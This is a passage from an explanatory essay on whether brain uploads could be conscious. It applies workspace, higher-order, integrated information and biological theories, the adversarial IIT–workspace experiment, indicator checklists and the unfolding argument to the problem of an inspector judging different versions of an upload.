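Much of this conclusion comes from how Bekkers and Ciaunica define consciousness. They use the word for the process of living through something, which continues in dreamless sleep and under anaesthetic. Ruth's family would want to know whether the upload's headaches hurt, and learning that it isn't conscious in this sense might not tell them. Bekkers and Ciaunica reply that any experience a lifeless machine had would be so unlike human experience that it would need another name.

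*Can artificial systems become conscious?*, from September 2026, grants that simulated metabolism is physically different from real metabolism, but points out that this alone does not show that experience needs biology. Two different physical processes can do the same job, so a theorist who thinks experience needs biology also has to explain what living tissue contributes that a simulation would lack. Until someone does, an inspector can confirm that the chips are not alive but can't explain why that would matter to experience.

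### What the theories imply for Ruth's uploads

The table applies the theories to three of Ruth's versions. It assumes that they run on conventional computers.

| Theory | What the inspector should look for | Full emulation | Upload on autopilot | Compressed upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Information that many processes receive at once | Has experience | Experiences whatever the workspace still broadcasts | Has experience only if the smaller program kept a workspace |
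| Higher-order theories | Processes that represent the upload's own states | Has experience | Has experience only if the monitoring still runs | Has experience only if the smaller program kept the monitoring |
| Integrated information theory | Physical parts that form an integrated whole | Next to none | Next to none | Next to none |
| Biological theories | Living tissue | None | None | None |

The worry about competition fits the first two rows, where employers could remove experience by trimming the program, but not the last two. If IIT is right, Ruth lost nearly all her experience when engineers moved her to a conventional computer, so trimming the program afterwards could not remove much more. On that theory, an upload that saved 10% by pausing some of its processing would not have done so by removing human-like experience, which it already lacked.

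IIT implies that each of the 24 small complexes in Findlay and colleagues' machine would have a trace of experience, because each has a little integrated information. But that experience would belong to fragments of the hardware, and it would be much the same if the machine were running a spreadsheet.

Competition could still matter when employers choose hardware. If a neuromorphic chip supported experience but cost 10% more to run than a conventional one, uploads on conventional chips would replace the others, as in the earlier model. Uploads on neuromorphic chips might win instead, since engineers are developing those chips partly to save energy. In either case, a law to protect conscious uploads would have to regulate the chips, and an inspector who examined only the software could not tell which uploads were conscious.

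*AI and Consciousness* also notes that machines might meet IIT's standard for consciousness more easily than those of other theories, because engineers could design systems with as much integrated information as they liked. These systems would not have to be intelligent. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that, according to IIT, a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, even if it did nothing interesting. Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious. An inspector who trusted IIT might therefore conclude that Ruth's upload was not conscious but that the equipment next to it was highly conscious.

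### Testing two theories against each other

Supporters of rival theories usually run their own experiments and interpret their own results. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Leading supporters of both theories helped design the study and agreed in advance which results would count against each one. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

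Of the study's 256 participants, 120 had fMRI scans, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. They watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They had to spot two particular images, such as one face and one object, and about half of the images were of other kinds, irrelevant to the task. The theories made different predictions about three things.

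| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Mainly at the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex must hold it too | The back held both the kind of image and the way it faced. The prefrontal cortex held the kind of image but little or nothing about the way it faced |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and again when it vanishes | Some activity at the back lasted. The prefrontal cortex responded when images appeared, but not as predicted when they vanished |
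| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | The prefrontal cortex and the areas that recognise the image, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

The electrodes gave the clearest results. A computer could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, compared with about 70% using activity in the prefrontal cortex. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back showed activity that tracked how long an image lasted, but that was enough for IIT to pass that part of the test. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the two bursts that workspace theory predicted.

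Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing second burst the most serious problem for workspace theory. The same prefrontal areas responded strongly when an image appeared, so the method could evidently detect a response there. For IIT, the most serious problem is the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex. That result is less secure, because one of the main analyses had only 12 electrodes in the first two visual areas. A second way of measuring the connections, not planned as the main test, gave workspace theory some support.

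The study has limited relevance to uploads because it tested the theories' predictions about where in the brain consciousness arises. Researchers can't yet test the theories' computational or mathematical cores directly. A supporter of workspace theory could respond to the results by placing the workspace outside the prefrontal cortex while keeping the idea that consciousness depends on broadcasting information. The inspector needs to know whether that idea is right, wherever the broadcasting happens. The participants also saw every image clearly, so the study did not compare conscious and unconscious perception.

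*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) argues that the study's most important lesson concerns the measurements, not the theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes planned tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. These should provide better measurements, because researchers can seldom record single neurons in people.

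An upload would remove the problem of measurement, because the inspector could record every neuron in the visual areas of Ruth's emulation while it watched the same faces. But a faithful emulation would produce the same signals as Ruth's brain whether or not it had experience. The recordings might help researchers choose between theories of Ruth's brain, but could not show whether the chosen theory also applied to the emulation.

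### A checklist of indicators

An inspector who can't tell which theory is right could use several at once. In 2023 nineteen philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, published a report that did this for AI systems. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) summarises the method as taking the leading theories, working out what each would require of a machine, and checking whether the machine has it.

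The report listed fourteen *indicators*. Those from global workspace theory include separate modules, a workspace of limited capacity, and broadcast from the workspace to all the modules. One from higher-order theories is a monitor that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise. Others come from work on goals and bodies, and from recurrent processing theory, according to which perception becomes conscious when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones.

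*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared online in 2025, presents a revised version of the method. A system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but no system passes or fails. How much better a candidate it is depends on how much confidence one has in the theories behind the indicators.

The checklist adds almost nothing for a full emulation, because if Ruth's brain has the indicators, a copy of all its processing has them too. It is more useful for the upload on autopilot and the compressed upload, where an inspector could use it to find out which indicators the engineers had removed.

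The result would still depend on how likely the inspector thinks each theory of consciousness is. Suppose she gives global workspace theory a 30% chance of being right, higher-order theories 20%, IIT 30% and biological theories 20%. She finds that an upload on autopilot still broadcasts information but no longer monitors itself. If she treats each theory's verdict as a plain yes or no, she should give the upload a 30% chance of having experience and the full emulation a 50% chance. A colleague who gives the same theories 60%, 30%, 5% and 5% would get 60% and 90% from the same records.

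*From cacophony to hierarchy* develops a more elaborate model of this kind. It notes that Butlin and colleagues' method assumes the right computation is enough for consciousness, and it tries to include theories that deny this. The model sorts theories by the level at which they place consciousness, from outward behaviour through computation and causal structure to the organism and its surroundings. In trial runs on current language models, the estimated chance of consciousness ranged from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on the assumptions. The paper warns that these figures show how sensitive the model is to its assumptions and do not measure how likely the systems are to be conscious.

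Firms could also exploit a public checklist. If the law protected any upload with a workspace and a monitor, or gave its owner a subsidy, a firm could add small versions of both to a compressed program. The inspector would need to know whether the additions did the same job as the originals, and no theory specifies that job precisely enough to settle every case.

### The unfolding argument

A more general reason to doubt what inspection can show starts from the fact that a circuit with a loop and a circuit without one can give the same outputs for the same inputs. Suppose each press of a button switches a light on if it is off, and off if it is on. One circuit does this with a loop that feeds the light's present state back into the calculation. Another does it without a loop, for up to four presses, by passing a record of each press down a chain of delays to a final gate, which turns the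 light on if the number of presses is odd. Both circuits respond in the same way to all sixteen possible sequences of pressing and not pressing over four moments.

The second circuit is an *unfolded* version of the first. Signals run through it in one direction only, so its φs is zero. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, a 2014 paper by supporters of IIT, compares a network that has loops with a one-way network that behaves identically for four steps, and concludes that the first would be conscious and the second would not.

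In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue against integrated information theory (IIT) and every other theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure.

1. Scientific tests of consciousness depend on what people report or do.
2. For any network with loops, there is a one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. An experiment that relies on outputs therefore cannot distinguish the two networks.
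4. Researchers cannot use the networks' inner workings to decide which is conscious, because they are still trying to find out how inner workings relate to consciousness.
5. If the one-way network is conscious, theories that require loops are false. If it isn't, no experiment could show this, and the theories are outside science.

Supporters of IIT accept the second step. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives its own example of three circuits that all open a tollgate after eight coins but have different causal structures, and uses the slogan "Being is not doing". On this view, we should expect behaviour not to reveal experience.

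Defenders of IIT mainly respond by rejecting the fourth step. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises their view that scientists can fairly use what they already know about the insides of a human being when comparing one with an unknown system. In the procedure Marshall and colleagues describe, researchers test the theory on healthy adults, who can say what they experience, and then apply it to systems that can't be tested in the same way. Physicists similarly trust what their theories imply about the centre of the Sun, which nobody has visited, because those theories have succeeded elsewhere.

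In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that IIT undermines its own starting point. They argue that if experience can change while everything a person says stays the same, nobody can trust reports of experience. But IIT's list of the properties of experience depends on such reports.

The objection that reports are unreliable evidence of experience seems too strong for humans. Nobody can unfold a living brain, and people's reports may follow their experience closely even if a machine could produce the same words without it. Similarly, a working thermometer is reliable even though someone could build a fake one that showed the right temperature by luck. The objection is more serious for uploads, because engineers could build one that gives the same reports without experience, and a compressed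 upload might be an example.

The fourth step of the unfolding argument is harder to defend as a rule for studying people. Researchers can learn from reports which brain activity usually accompanies experience, then look for that activity in a patient who can't speak. They have good reason to expect it to mean the same thing, since the patient also has a human brain. That reason doesn't apply to a compressed upload. The argument is therefore a weak objection to IIT as a theory of the human brain, but it gives strong grounds for avoiding confident verdicts on software.

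### Why the problem is not confined to IIT

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel showed in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) that a similar problem affects most theories of consciousness. A test of any such theory compares a prediction, which researchers derive from the theory and data about the system's inner workings, with an inference from what the system says or does. If the prediction is that a woman sees nothing, but she says that she sees a red apple, the theory has failed.

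Suppose someone could replace the system with one that gave exactly the same reports but worked differently inside. The experience inferred from the reports would stay the same. The theory's prediction would change for at least some such replacements, unless the theory made the same prediction for every system. The prediction and the inference would then disagree for at least one of the two systems, so the theory would be false. Such a replacement seems to exist for almost any theory, so almost every theory would be false before anyone ran an experiment.

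A theory could avoid this by making its predictions depend entirely on reports, for example by holding that a system is conscious of whatever it says it is conscious of. The prediction and the inference would then always match, so no experiment could refute the theory. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that a testable theory must lie between these extremes, with inner workings and reports that are related but need not always correspond.

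A compressed upload makes the problem practical for global workspace theory. If the smaller program has no workspace but says, as Ruth would, that the office is cold and her head hurts, the report and the theory cannot both be right. The inspector can establish from the records that there is no workspace and that the upload complained, but not whether the report or the theory is right.

### Applying theories of people to uploads

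Researchers developed all these theories by studying people and some animals. In an awake person, broadcast, self-monitoring, loops between neurons, living tissue and reports of experience occur together. Experiments can briefly separate some of them, as when a person responds to an image without reporting that they saw it, but nobody has yet studied a human workspace that was not made of living cells.

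Someone inspecting an upload has a problem similar to that of a person who has only ever seen candles. That person could learn that a taller wick gives more light and that a draught puts the light out. Their theory of candles might be excellent and still not tell them whether a lamp without a flame could shine. They could find out by looking at one, but the inspector has no comparable way to see whether an upload has experience.

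Much of the brain's computation seems to involve no experience. Gidon and colleagues point out that people are conscious of the results of only some levels of the brain's processing, and that nobody knows why only those levels feel like something. An inspector would therefore not know which features of the conscious levels a compressed program had to keep to preserve experience.

The *perturbational complexity index*, a measure that hospitals might one day want to use on uploads, illustrates the difficulty. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into a person's brain, record the response through the scalp and calculate how complex it is. The index is high when people are awake or dreaming and low in deep sleep or under most anaesthetics. Marshall and colleagues consider it one of the most accurate signs of consciousness in patients, and count it as a success for IIT, which inspired it. Researchers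 set the cutoff between conscious and unconscious people by testing volunteers and patients who could later say whether they had experienced anything.

An inspector could simulate the same pulse in Ruth's full emulation. A faithful emulation would respond as her brain does and get the score of someone awake. Supporters of IIT would reject the result, even though their theory inspired the test, because the pulse disturbed only simulated neurons and the physical computer is barely integrated. They would expect the upload to feel next to nothing. A compressed upload might not have a simulated cortex to disturb.
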